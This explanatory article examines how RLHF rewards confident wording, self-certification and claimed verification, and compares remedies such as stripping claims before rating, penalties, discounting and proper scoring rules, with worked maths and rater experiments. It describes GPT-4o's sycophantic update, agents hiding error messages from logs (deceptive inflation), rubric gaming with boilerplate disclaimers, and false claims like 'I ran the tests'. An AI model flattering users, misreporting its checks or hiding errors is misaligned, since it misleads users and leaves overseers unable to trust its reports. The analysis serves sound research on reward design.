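# Removing Models' Claims of Confidence and Correctness Before Human Rating

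## What models claim about their own answers, and how ratings become training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text. Developers then train them further on judgements of their answers, and many of those judgements come from people. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the chosen one. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

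People who judge answers cannot always tell which one is right, and they tend to score assertive answers higher whether or not the assertions are true. Wording such as "definitely", "I checked this" or "this answer is complete" can therefore raise an answer's rating without adding anything about its subject. One possible fix is to delete such wording before anyone rates the answer, or to penalize it. The kind of wording, and where in the training loop it is rewarded, would determine whether this removes the incentive to overstate and whether it preserves honest expressions of doubt.

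### From a rating to a changed model

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard pipeline into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of instructions and responses. Next, the model generates several responses to each prompt, people rank or compare them, and the developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. In production, companies usually keep collecting comparisons and updating the reward model.

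The reward model stands in for people because human feedback costs money. People are also inconsistent, which is why, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, raters compare two answers at a time. One rater's seven out of ten may be another's five, yet both can point to the better answer. The usual formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives, links those choices to scores. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

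P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the rater picks A. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training moves the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Raters' preference for confident wording enters the scores here because the formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that raters see pairs of answers that differ only in the word "definitely", and pick the version with the word 60 times in 100. The best-fitting scores then favour that version by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, and nothing limits this bonus to true sentences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats ratings as noisy, partial observations of what people value. But a consistent preference for assertive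 wording does not average out the way noise does, so the reward model learns it along with everything else that raters like.

The final stage can amplify the raters' preference for confident wording. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the exact solution to that problem, in which a score gap of Δ multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(Δ/β). If the starting model wrote "definitely" half the time, then with β = 1 the trained model would write it 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, the odds would be 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the word would appear in 98% of answers. Real training runs can stop well short of this optimum, so the actual share may be lower. Direct preference optimisation, which skips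 the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, relies on the same solution, so it also passes on the raters' preference.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ratings become training. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them against a mix of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began rolling it back three days after completing the release. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, from the RLHF Book, attributes the failure to the click signal overpowering the primary rewards.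 OpenAI more cautiously believes that several changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The episode concerned agreeableness rather than confidence, but a preference for confident answers could influence training in the same way.

A language model can also grade answers, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) give the basic reward as a weighted sum of the automated grader's scores on each criterion. The grader may carry over the biases of its underlying model, and people can also write criteria that favor confidence. The instructions in *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, flag any criterion that rewards "I don't know" over reasonable assumptions and usable analysis. They call for replacing a criterion such as "Labels any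 assumed values as assumptions" with one that checks whether the answer states the value and applies it consistently. There is a case for this, because a model rewarded for evasive answers will learn to give them. But the revised criterion no longer rewards a model in training for labeling its assumptions.

A model can also earn credit for caution it has no grounds for, much as it can for unfounded confidence. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses, criteria that reward an answer for containing something carry 90.2% of the weight, and boilerplate disclaimers are enough to satisfy some of these criteria.

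### Four kinds of statement in one answer

Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and what it cost, and a model produces this:

> The Sydney Harbour Bridge definitely opened in 1932. I checked this against official records. It probably cost about ten million pounds, though I am unsure. This answer is complete and accurate.

Only the date and the price are about the bridge. The rest is about the answer or how the model arrived at it.

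| Words | Kind of statement | What it concerns | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "definitely" | booster | how sure to be of the date | the model's record over many such statements |
| "I checked this against official records" | verification claim | something the model did | a log of its searches |
| "probably", "though I am unsure" | hedge | how sure to be of the price | the model's record over many such statements |
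| "This answer is complete and accurate" | self-certification | the answer itself | checking everything else in it |

A booster is a word or phrase that raises expressed certainty, such as "definitely" in "The Sydney Harbour Bridge definitely opened on 19 March 1932." Removing the word doesn't change the stated date, which anyone can check in Papers Past's *Sydney Bridge* (1933), a newspaper report from the year after the opening. The word can still help a reader who can't look up the date, provided that the model uses it mostly in statements that turn out to be true.

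The verification claim is different because it reports an event. A log of the model's tool calls would show whether it consulted official records, but a rater who sees only the answer has no such log. Looking up the date does not settle the question, since a model can get the date right without consulting anything. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, measured a closely related problem. The model under test, Qwen3-32B, read a small table with one value missing and could make a single call to fetch it. In one experiment, with 64 cases in which the missing value mattered, the model gave a definite answer without sufficient evidence 21 times. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by accident. A rater with an answer key would have passed the eleven. These results show that a model can be right without having checked, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is,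 because the tasks were artificial and, in a separate test, a second model, Gemma 4, made the call in all 512 of its first responses.

Even a log can mislead if the tools leave relevant information out of it. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a language model judged whether tool output supported an assistant's answer. When the tool's message left out a relevant disclosure, the verifying model accepted claims it should have rejected. Restoring the disclosure reversed its judgement in most cases.

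*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which concerns how models relay documents, defines hedging as weakening the epistemic status of a claim while keeping the core claim, as when "confirmed" becomes "claims". Leaving out details does not count. In the bridge answer, the core claim is that the bridge cost about ten million pounds, and the doubt is justified because sources give different totals. The 1933 newspaper report gives the transport minister's total as £10,057,170, which includes the approaches, land and interest. The Sydney Harbour Bridge Museum gives £6.25 million. The Institution of Civil Engineers, in ICE's *Sydney Harbour Bridge*, gives £4.2 million, close to the builder's original tender. A reader who sees "I am unsure" has reason to check the figure before relying on it. A better hedge would have said that the figure depends on which costs are counted.

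The remaining kind of claim is self-certification, a statement that the answer itself is correct, complete or good. The instructions for an automated grader in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) define unsupported self-certification as a response asserting that it is organised, comprehensive, correct or long enough "instead of demonstrating" it. One of the paper's trained models produced the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." Shan and Shao give "I have ensured safety" as another example. A reader could in principle check such a sentence, but only by checking the rest of the answer, and by then the sentence adds nothing. In the bridge answer, the self-certification also covers a price that was described as doubtful in the previous sentence.

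*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a procedure in which one model extracts every checkable claim from a response and another marks each as correct, incorrect or not verifiable. The date would easily be marked correct, while the result for the price would depend on which figure the checker used. "I checked this against official records" would presumably be marked not verifiable, because the checker is given the claim and the response but no record of what the model that wrote the response did.

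### Calibration

Boosters and hedges need a different test, which uses many statements. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its statements are right. If a model makes 100 statements at 80% confidence and 80 are true, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are true, it is overconfident, and if 95 are true, it is underconfident. A single statement can't show whether a model is calibrated, so a model that states 80% confidence in the bridge's correct opening date has not made an error by being less than certain.

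A calibrated model can still be unhelpful. If two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, one might attach 80% confidence to every answer, while the other attaches 90% to 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and 40% to the remaining 20, of which 8 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the reader decide which answers to double-check.

"Definitely" and "probably" don't give a numerical probability, so the closest check is to count how often sentences with each word are true. Suppose a model writes "definitely" in 100 sentences and 95 of them are true. Training then rewards the word wherever it appears, and the model starts using it in 200 more sentences, of which 130 are true. Now 225 of the 300 sentences with "definitely" are true, so the word's reliability has dropped from 95% to 75%, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

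### Four remedies

Stripping means deleting or neutralising confidence language, verification claims and self-certification before the rater sees an answer. The bridge answer would become "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. It cost about ten million pounds." The "about" stays because it marks the figure as rounded, not doubtful. The rater scores the short version, and the developer assigns that score to the full text the model wrote. This broad form of stripping removes hedges as well as boosters. A narrower version could leave hedges alone, but it would require deciding, phrase by phrase, what counts as a hedge.

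A flat penalty leaves the text as it is and deducts a fixed amount for a kind of wording, say half a point for each "definitely", whether or not the sentence is true. The bridge answer would lose half a point even though its date is correct. A rubric could penalize self-certification this way, because rubrics can include criteria with negative weights. For example, one health rubric that Wang and colleagues reproduce deducts five points when an answer on neck pain omits certain advice about seeing a professional.

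With discounting, the grader reads the claims but is told to give them no credit. Wang and colleagues told their grader not to reward claims of correctness or rubric compliance alone. For criteria about content, the grader had to quote the supporting text, and a script checked the quotations against the response. *MetaRubric* (2026) includes a similar, shorter instruction: "Do not reward generic reassurance or unsupported certainty." The instructions from Wang and colleagues add that a self-certifying sentence must not cancel genuine evidence elsewhere, so the claims earn no credit but bring no penalty. The bridge answer would keep whatever it earned for the date and the price and get nothing for its second and fourth sentences. Developers could put the same instruction in the guidelines for human raters.

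The remaining remedy keeps statements of confidence in the answer and rewards the model for their accuracy. The developer asks the model to state its confidence as a probability and applies a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. One such rule deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. At 80% confidence, the deduction is 0.04 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false. At 100% confidence, the deduction is 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false.

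Unlike the other three, this remedy needs someone to know whether each statement is true, which can be awkward, as with the price of the bridge. "About ten million pounds" is true if the answer key uses the minister's total, and the model is then penalized slightly for its doubt. If the key uses the museum's £6.25 million, the same sentence is false and the doubt reduces the model's penalty.

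## What theory predicts from removing, penalising or scoring confidence

Employers also face this problem when they decide promotions. They need information that the candidates hold, but the candidates want the promotion and so spend part of their working time trying to influence the decision-maker instead of doing their jobs. In 1988, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed these "influence activities" in a joint paper, and Milgrom also did so in a paper of his own. The firm loses that working time even if the decision-maker sees through the lobbying.

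A firm can discourage lobbying for a promotion by leaving the boss less to decide or by narrowing the pay gap that makes the promotion worth lobbying for. It can also stop candidates from making their case, and at least one firm has done something like this by hiding employees' self-ratings from the managers who rated them. Removing a language model's claims of confidence and correctness before human rating takes the same approach. It also has the same drawback, because candidates know things about themselves and a boss who hears nothing from them decides with less information.

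The comparison is imperfect, since an employee has a fixed number of hours, while a model can write "definitely" without doing less work on the answer. But confident wording can still weaken training. If it can protect a wrong answer from a low score, correct answers have less of a scoring advantage, and training pushes less hard towards them.

### What the rater cannot see

Influencing the evaluator raises a model's reward only where the evaluator has an incomplete view of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards in that situation. In its model, a policy (the trained system's way of acting) produces a sequence of events s with a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which events could have produced it. The rater then chooses between two logs by the usual logistic formula,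 with each log valued at the average value of the events the rater thinks possible. Training recovers this apparent value, G_obs(s), and rewards the policy for it.

Apparent value can exceed true value or fall short of it, so Lang and colleagues define two errors:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy shows deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates it more, on average, than the truly best policy and it also looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if the rater underestimates it less, on average, but it delivers less true value than the best policy. For example, a student might spend a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done and leave no time to plan next week's. The main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observation. In that case, if the highest-rated policy is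 not the truly best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

In one example of inflation, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. A rater who finds nothing in the log about a package may think that the agent skipped it, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations with a synthetic rater, the agent switched to installing with errors visible at exactly the level of rater suspicion that the theory predicted. Overjustification occurs in a similar example, where a successful installation leaves no message. If the rater is too suspicious of a missing message, training teaches the agent to print long, unwanted logs.

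Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the rater's beliefs, which a developer could do if they knew precisely what those beliefs were. The correction led to the policy that was actually best in three of four test settings. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors, because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so raters could not tell the two cases apart. The test settings are tiny and hand-built, and the theorem assumes unlimited comparison data, so I would trust these results for the direction of the incentive but not for its size in a real chatbot.

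Lang and colleagues deliberately exclude the case where the agent can simply tell the rater how things went. In their model, the observation depends only on what happened. Their example of the excluded case is an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures the owner that they are growing when they are not. "I ran the tests" is a claim of this kind. The agent in the installation example had to redirect the errors, whereas a false verification claim takes one sentence, so inflation should be easier where raters believe such claims. Deleting the claim returns the rater to the setting of the theorem, where hiding errors can still be rewarded. Overjustification may get worse, because a model that has run the tests but gets no credit for saying so has a reason to paste in pages of test output.

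### When a self-report is worth collecting

Hiding self-reports makes sense only if they are worth little. In *Self-evaluations*, Silva (2020) modelled when a firm should collect them. A worker has a value v, and the firm wants to reward the worker only if v exceeds a cost c, but every worker wants the reward. The worker knows more about v than the firm does, and the firm commits to a reward rule before seeing a noisy test result. The report is cheap talk, the economists' term for a message that costs nothing to send and comes with no proof.

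If a job takes a single skill and better workers tend to get better results, the firm gains nothing from a worker's report. Silva gives the example of a telemarketing firm that already has each worker's sales record. Every good worker would ask to be judged by sales, a measure the firm could have chosen without asking. In a tenure decision, however, a strong researcher and a strong teacher would choose different measures. The candidate's report is then useful to the university, provided that it determines which measure the university uses.

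A numerical example from the paper shows how such a choice can work. Workers are worth 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 to the firm, each equally likely, and a reward costs the firm 0.5. They pass a test with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, so the 0.6 worker nearly always fails despite being worth more than the reward costs. If the firm has only the test result to go on, it does best to reward everyone who passes. If workers can instead choose in advance whether to be rewarded for passing or for failing, the 0.9 worker picks passing, the 0.6 worker picks failing, and each gets the reward 90% of the time. The 0.1 worker has a 50% chance either way, so gains nothing from the choice. Although the workers offer no proof of their worth, letting them choose raises the firm's average gain per worker from about 0.057 to 0.083.

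A model has as much reason to write "This answer is complete and accurate" when its answer is wrong as when it is right. Silva calls it pointless to ask workers whether they did a good job and then reward those who say yes. The incentives can differ for a stated confidence if the developer attaches terms to it. Saying "90%" could mean accepting a large loss if the answer is wrong in return for a slightly larger gain if it is right, which should benefit only a model that is probably right.

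Silva's result applies only partly to chatbots. Silva's firm uses the report just to decide whom to reward, so a report that doesn't improve that decision has no value to the firm. But a person reading a chatbot's answer uses the stated confidence to decide what to double-check, so it can be worth training a model to state its confidence accurately even if the grader learns nothing from that confidence.

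### A worked rating model

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how the remedies differ. An answer is right with chance p, and the model being trained knows p. The rater gives the answer 1 point unless they find an error, in which case it gets 0. Raters find the error in a wrong answer with chance 0.6 if the model hedged and 0.4 if it was assertive, because assertive wording makes them less inclined to look. The expected scores are

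hedged: 1 − 0.6(1 − p)

assertive: 1 − 0.4(1 − p)

At p = 0.7, hedging scores 0.82 and assertion scores 0.88. The advantage of assertion is 0.2(1 − p), so it is largest when the answer is most likely to be wrong, which is also when assertion does readers the most harm. The advantage is 0.02 points at p = 0.9 and 0.14 at p = 0.3. A model trained on these scores learns to be assertive whatever the value of p.

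Suppose that stripping leaves raters finding errors with chance 0.5, whatever the model originally wrote. Both versions then earn 1 − 0.5(1 − p), or 0.85 at p = 0.7. Compare this with a flat penalty of 0.1 on assertive answers:

| Chance of being right | Hedged | Assertive | Either, after stripping | Assertive, after a 0.1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
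| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Stripping removes the incentive to overstate but adds no incentive to be calibrated. Wording no longer affects the score, so the score gap Δ in the formula for the fully trained model is zero, and the odds of "definitely" stay where the starting model had them. This is a good result if the starting model used the word well, but a model that was already overconfident stays overconfident.

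Stripping also changes how much a model gains from being accurate. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.04 points to an assertive answer, 0.05 to a stripped one and 0.06 to a hedged one. For a model that has learned to be assertive, stripping therefore increases the gain from accuracy by 25%, which corresponds to an employer recovering the hours an employee spent lobbying.

The flat penalty does worse. The model now asserts when 0.2(1 − p) is greater than 0.1, or when p is below 0.5. It therefore asserts the answers it is likely to get wrong and hedges the rest, which is the reverse of calibration. Changing the size of the penalty moves this threshold, but the model still asserts only below it. With a penalty of 0.02 the model asserts whenever p is below 0.9, and with a penalty above 0.2 it never asserts.

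This perverse result depends on why raters favour assertive answers. In the model above, the only reason is that raters miss more errors in them. If raters instead gave every assertive answer the same bonus, right or wrong, a flat penalty of equal size would cancel it and have the same effect as stripping. A larger penalty would eliminate assertion. Both mechanisms could well operate at once, and a developer setting the penalty would need to know how much each contributes. Even in the best case, the penalty only matches stripping, because neither depends on whether the answer is right.

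### Rewards that depend on being right

To reward calibration, the developer has to score the same wording differently in right and wrong answers. The simplest way is a table with five outcomes. Take rewards of 1 for an assertive right answer, 0.6 for a hedged right one, 0 for no answer, −0.6 for a hedged wrong one and −3 for an assertive wrong one. These values are also invented. If the grader catches every error, the expected rewards are

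hedged: 0.6p − 0.6(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.6

assertive: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

Silence is best when p, the model's probability of being right, is below 0.5. Hedging is best between 0.5 and 6/7 (about 0.857), and assertion is best above that, so the model has a reason to base its choice on how likely it is to be right.

Not every reward table with plausible values does this. In his 2023 talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the 2026 work of the same name), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that supervised learning alone would not stop models from making things up, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback could make them more truthful and better at expressing uncertainty. An unconfirmed version of the talk's reward table has the values 1, 0.5, 0, −2 and −4, in the same order as above. If those values are right, the expected rewards are 2.5p − 2 for hedging and 5p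 − 4 for assertion.

The hedged reward is half the assertive one at every p. Both are negative below p = 0.8 and positive above it, so a model that maximised its reward would stay silent below 0.8 and assert above it. All three options tie at 0.8, so hedging with a word like "probably" is never strictly best. The table would still discourage confident guessing, which may have been its main purpose.

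A general condition explains the difference. Write h for the reward for a hedged right answer, and x and y for the losses on hedged and assertive wrong answers. Hedging is strictly best over some range of p only if

x/h < (y − x)/(1 − h).

The left side is the number of points a model risks for each point it can gain by giving a hedged answer instead of none. The right side is the same ratio for dropping the hedge. In the invented table the ratios are 1 and 6. In the version attributed to Schulman they are both 4, so whenever a model expects to score better by answering than by not answering, it expects to score best without a hedge. Changing that table's reward for a hedged wrong answer from −2 to −1 would make hedging best when the probability of being correct is between about 0.667 and 0.857.

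OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the same five outcomes without giving them numbers: "confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer". Both tables above satisfy this ranking, but only one ever makes hedging the best choice. The ranking doesn't specify how large the gaps between scores should be, and those gaps determine when the model hedges.

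The document's examples also complicate the order. On a hard maths problem, OpenAI marks a flawed solution that flags its doubtful assumption as having "minor issues", but marks "This question is too hard for me" as a violation. So a hedged wrong answer can rank above no answer if the model made a real attempt. Another example asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a fixed string that a model may have memorised. Giving the right hash plainly is fine, but adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor issue. When asked for a hash it has not memorised, the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool.

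The ranking comes from the version dated 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The August notes list a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and the removal of outdated guidance for older models, but don't mention the ranking. The ranking is also not a published reward function. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company wants models to follow a chain of command that includes the document. That statement does not specify how training would turn the five outcomes into scores.

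### When the grader misses errors

Both tables assume a grader who always knows whether an answer is right. Suppose instead that the rater from the worked model does the grading, and that undetected errors count as right answers. In the invented table, a hedged wrong answer then earns −0.6 with probability 0.6 and +0.6 with probability 0.4, averaging −0.12 instead of −0.6. An assertive wrong answer earns −3 with probability 0.4 and +1 with probability 0.6, averaging −0.6 instead of −3. Hedging is now best when the chance of being right is between about 0.17 and 0.55, rather than between 0.5 and 0.857. A model with a 60% chance of being right would therefore score better by asserting, although it should hedge under the perfect grader.

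The table attributed to Schulman degrades in a different way. Hedged and assertive wrong answers now both average −1, while an assertive right answer still scores twice as much as a hedged one. Assertion therefore beats hedging at every p above zero, and the value of p above which it beats silence falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

A developer could raise the penalties to compensate. In the invented table, penalties of −1.4 for a detected hedged error and −9 for a detected assertive one would restore the original limits exactly. But the developer would need to know how often raters miss each kind of error, and those rates are likely to vary between subjects such as arithmetic and medical advice. A penalty tuned for one subject would make the model too cautious or too assertive in another.

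Stripping can help here when combined with the table. The rater judges correctness from the stripped text, and the developer then applies the reward for the wording the model actually used. If the rater detects half of the wrong answers, whether asserted or hedged, assertion becomes best only above p = 0.71, much closer to the intended 0.857. The lower limit gets worse, though, because a hedged wrong answer now earns zero on average, so hedging beats silence at any p above zero. Larger penalties could fix that too, and the developer would need to estimate only one detection rate instead of two.

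### Scoring a stated probability

Five outcomes give the model only two levels of confidence. A scoring rule lets it state any probability. The squared-difference rule described earlier is known as the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A model that states confidence c and believes it has a chance p of being right expects a penalty of

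L(c) = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c².

To find the best c, take the derivative:

L′(c) = −2p(1 − c) + 2(1 − p)c = 2(c − p).

This is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above it, so the expected penalty is smallest at c = p. Expanding the squares shows what a misstatement costs:

L(c) = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model can avoid the (c − p)² part by stating its true confidence, but it can reduce p(1 − p) only with better information about whether its answer is correct. At p = 0.7, stating 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Stating 100% raises the penalty to 0.30 and stating 50% raises it to 0.25, so the rule discourages understatement as well as overstatement.

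Squaring the distance between c and the outcome matters because the unsquared distance would still reward overstatement, even though it depends on correctness. The penalty would be 1 − c for a right answer and c for a wrong one. The expected penalty would then be p + c(1 − 2p), which falls as c rises whenever p is above 0.5. A model with a 51% chance of being right would therefore minimise its expected penalty by claiming 100%.

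The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model could give an answer it knows is false, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Adding 1 point for a right answer removes this incentive. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Researchers have trained models with rewards of this kind. The model still has no reason to decline a question, since p² is never below the zero it would get for declining. A developer who wants refusals has to reward them separately.

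OpenAI's guidance is a practical obstacle to scoring confidence because it says models should express doubt in ordinary language, with phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for numbers. A developer could ask for the probability in a separate field during training and hide that field from users. The derivation doesn't show whether the model's ordinary wording would then match the hidden number, so this would need to be tested experimentally.

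Missed errors distort this rule as well. If a grader catches half of all errors, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an 85% chance of being marked right, so the model learns to state 85%. If the grader also sees the stated confidence and is swayed by it, the distortion grows. For example, if the share of errors caught falls steadily from 60% at 0% stated confidence to 40% at 100%, the best confidence to state for the same answer rises to about 90%. Hiding the stated confidence from the grader therefore helps, but the best confidence to state stays above 70% as long as the grader misses errors.

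### What the rater loses

Deleting a claim takes useful information from the rater if the claim is more common in right answers than in wrong ones and the rater has no other way to check them. In another example with invented numbers, half of 100 coding answers include "I ran the tests". Of the 50 with the claim, 45 are right, compared with 30 of the 50 without it. A rater who can't run the code and must choose between one answer of each kind should choose the one with the claim, and will pick a right answer 90% of the time. With the claim deleted, the rater can only guess, and will pick a right answer 75% of the time. The rater would lose nothing from the deletion if they could run the code, or if the claim were equally common in right and wrong answers.

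But rewarding the claim makes it less informative, as with "definitely" earlier, until every answer includes it and it no longer distinguishes one answer from another. Removing the claim only from the rater's copy avoids this, and users still see the full answer. Raters judge somewhat less accurately during training, but the claim may stay informative for the people who later rely on it.

Whether stripping helps raters overall depends on the model they are rating. In the worked example, raters catch 60% of hedged errors and 40% of assertive ones, but 50% of either kind after stripping. If the model is overconfident and four in five of its wrong answers are assertive, raters catch 44% of errors without stripping, so stripping helps them. If the model hedges in the right places and four in five of its wrong answers are hedged, raters catch 56% without stripping, so stripping hurts them by removing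 the hedges that show where errors are likely.

Self-certification is the safest kind of statement to delete, because "this answer is complete" doesn't identify anything specific for a rater to check. A hedge on one figure shows the rater which figure to check, which is a reason to keep hedges if someone can reliably separate them from the other statements. A developer could replace verification claims with the log of what the model did. If the log is complete and someone reads it, the rater would have evidence that the model can't produce just by writing that it checked.

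## Experiments on people who rate model answers

In the worked rating model, raters had a 60% chance of finding an error in a hedged answer and a 40% chance in an assertive one. Those numbers were invented, but several research teams have recorded how people reacted to confident and doubtful versions of model answers.

The experiments measure three possible effects of a confident tone. It might raise an answer's rating. It might increase trust, so that people think the answer more likely to be right or act on it without checking. It might also keep them from finding an error. These effects need not occur together. Someone who reads that the Sydney Harbour Bridge "definitely" opened in 1932 could find the word pompous and deduct a point, yet still believe the date and not look it up. In RLHF, the reward model receives only the rating, so trust and missed errors affect training only by changing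 the rating.

### Assertive and cautious versions of an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran an early controlled experiment on tone. They first used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered a text's overall rating. Crowdworkers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked the errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt also lowered it, but by much less.

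The researchers also showed raters some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch makes a response irrelevant but no less factually accurate, yet raters marked more factual errors in these responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impression of an answer influences how they judge each kind of error.

For the main experiment, they added a hidden instruction to the prompts of five models. One instruction asked for answers written "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another for answers written "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no added instruction. This produced 1,500 outputs and, with quality checks, 7,200 annotations. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The authors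 then checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the two sets of judges found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the authors found about twice as many in the assertive answers. Misstatements of the prompt followed a similar pattern. Complex language did not have this effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors at nearly the same rate regardless of complexity, although the authors found fewer in the complex answers.

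Dividing the crowdworkers' rate by the authors' rate gives a crude estimate of the share of errors the crowdworkers caught, which was 57% in cautious answers and 9% in assertive ones. The estimate is crude because crowdworkers may have marked some errors that weren't there. Still, the gap is in the direction the worked model assumed, and it is wider than the model's.

The authors' counts are small, though. Their percentages are consistent with 6 faulty answers out of 48 cautious ones and 14 out of 57 assertive ones. Crowdworkers marked answers as faulty less often than the authors did, by 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones. With those counts, the 17-point difference between these gaps has a standard error of roughly 8 points. The authors also acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect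 better than its size.

The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they probably did little of this. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes per pair. An assertive tone may matter most when people have so little time to look things up.

### What the cautious instruction changed besides tone

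The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals lowered ratings more than any other error in the first experiment, so they would have lowered the average rating of the cautious answers even if raters had not cared about tone. The cautious answers received the lowest ratings. They also tended to be shorter, and Hosking and colleagues suggest that they contained fewer factual statements that could be wrong.

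In one of the paper's examples, the instructions changed the content of the answer as well as its tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B gave a recipe under the assertive instruction. Under the cautious one, it wrote that it did not know much about sloe gin and described how ordinary gin is made. A rater may therefore prefer the first answer because it includes the recipe, regardless of its tone.

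Across the outputs, assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that this does not show which causes which. Raters may like an answer because it is assertive, or a good answer may seem assertive to them. The wording of the task makes the second explanation more plausible, because raters of tone gave a single score for how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a clear, well-supported answer is persuasive even without boosters.

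Refusals distort the comparison between the assertive instruction and the baseline less, because they were already rare in the baseline. The assertive instruction raised quality ratings only slightly over the baseline. This comparison may be the better guide to what a developer would see in practice, where the usual choice is between a plain answer and a more confident one.

Hosking and colleagues also offer what they call preliminary evidence about how RLHF affects assertiveness. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, received higher assertiveness scores than the other models at the same level of quality. But the models differed in many ways besides their training on human preferences, so this comparison can't show that RLHF caused the difference.

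The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and those scores reflected the errors more closely than the scores from people who rated only quality. Asking raters to look for particular mistakes before they score an answer may therefore make their ratings more sensitive to mistakes without editing the answers.

### How likely people think an answer is to be right

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured trust by having participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs and did not show to participants. The two main experiments had 301 participants, who each judged 40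 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 supplied answers to multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

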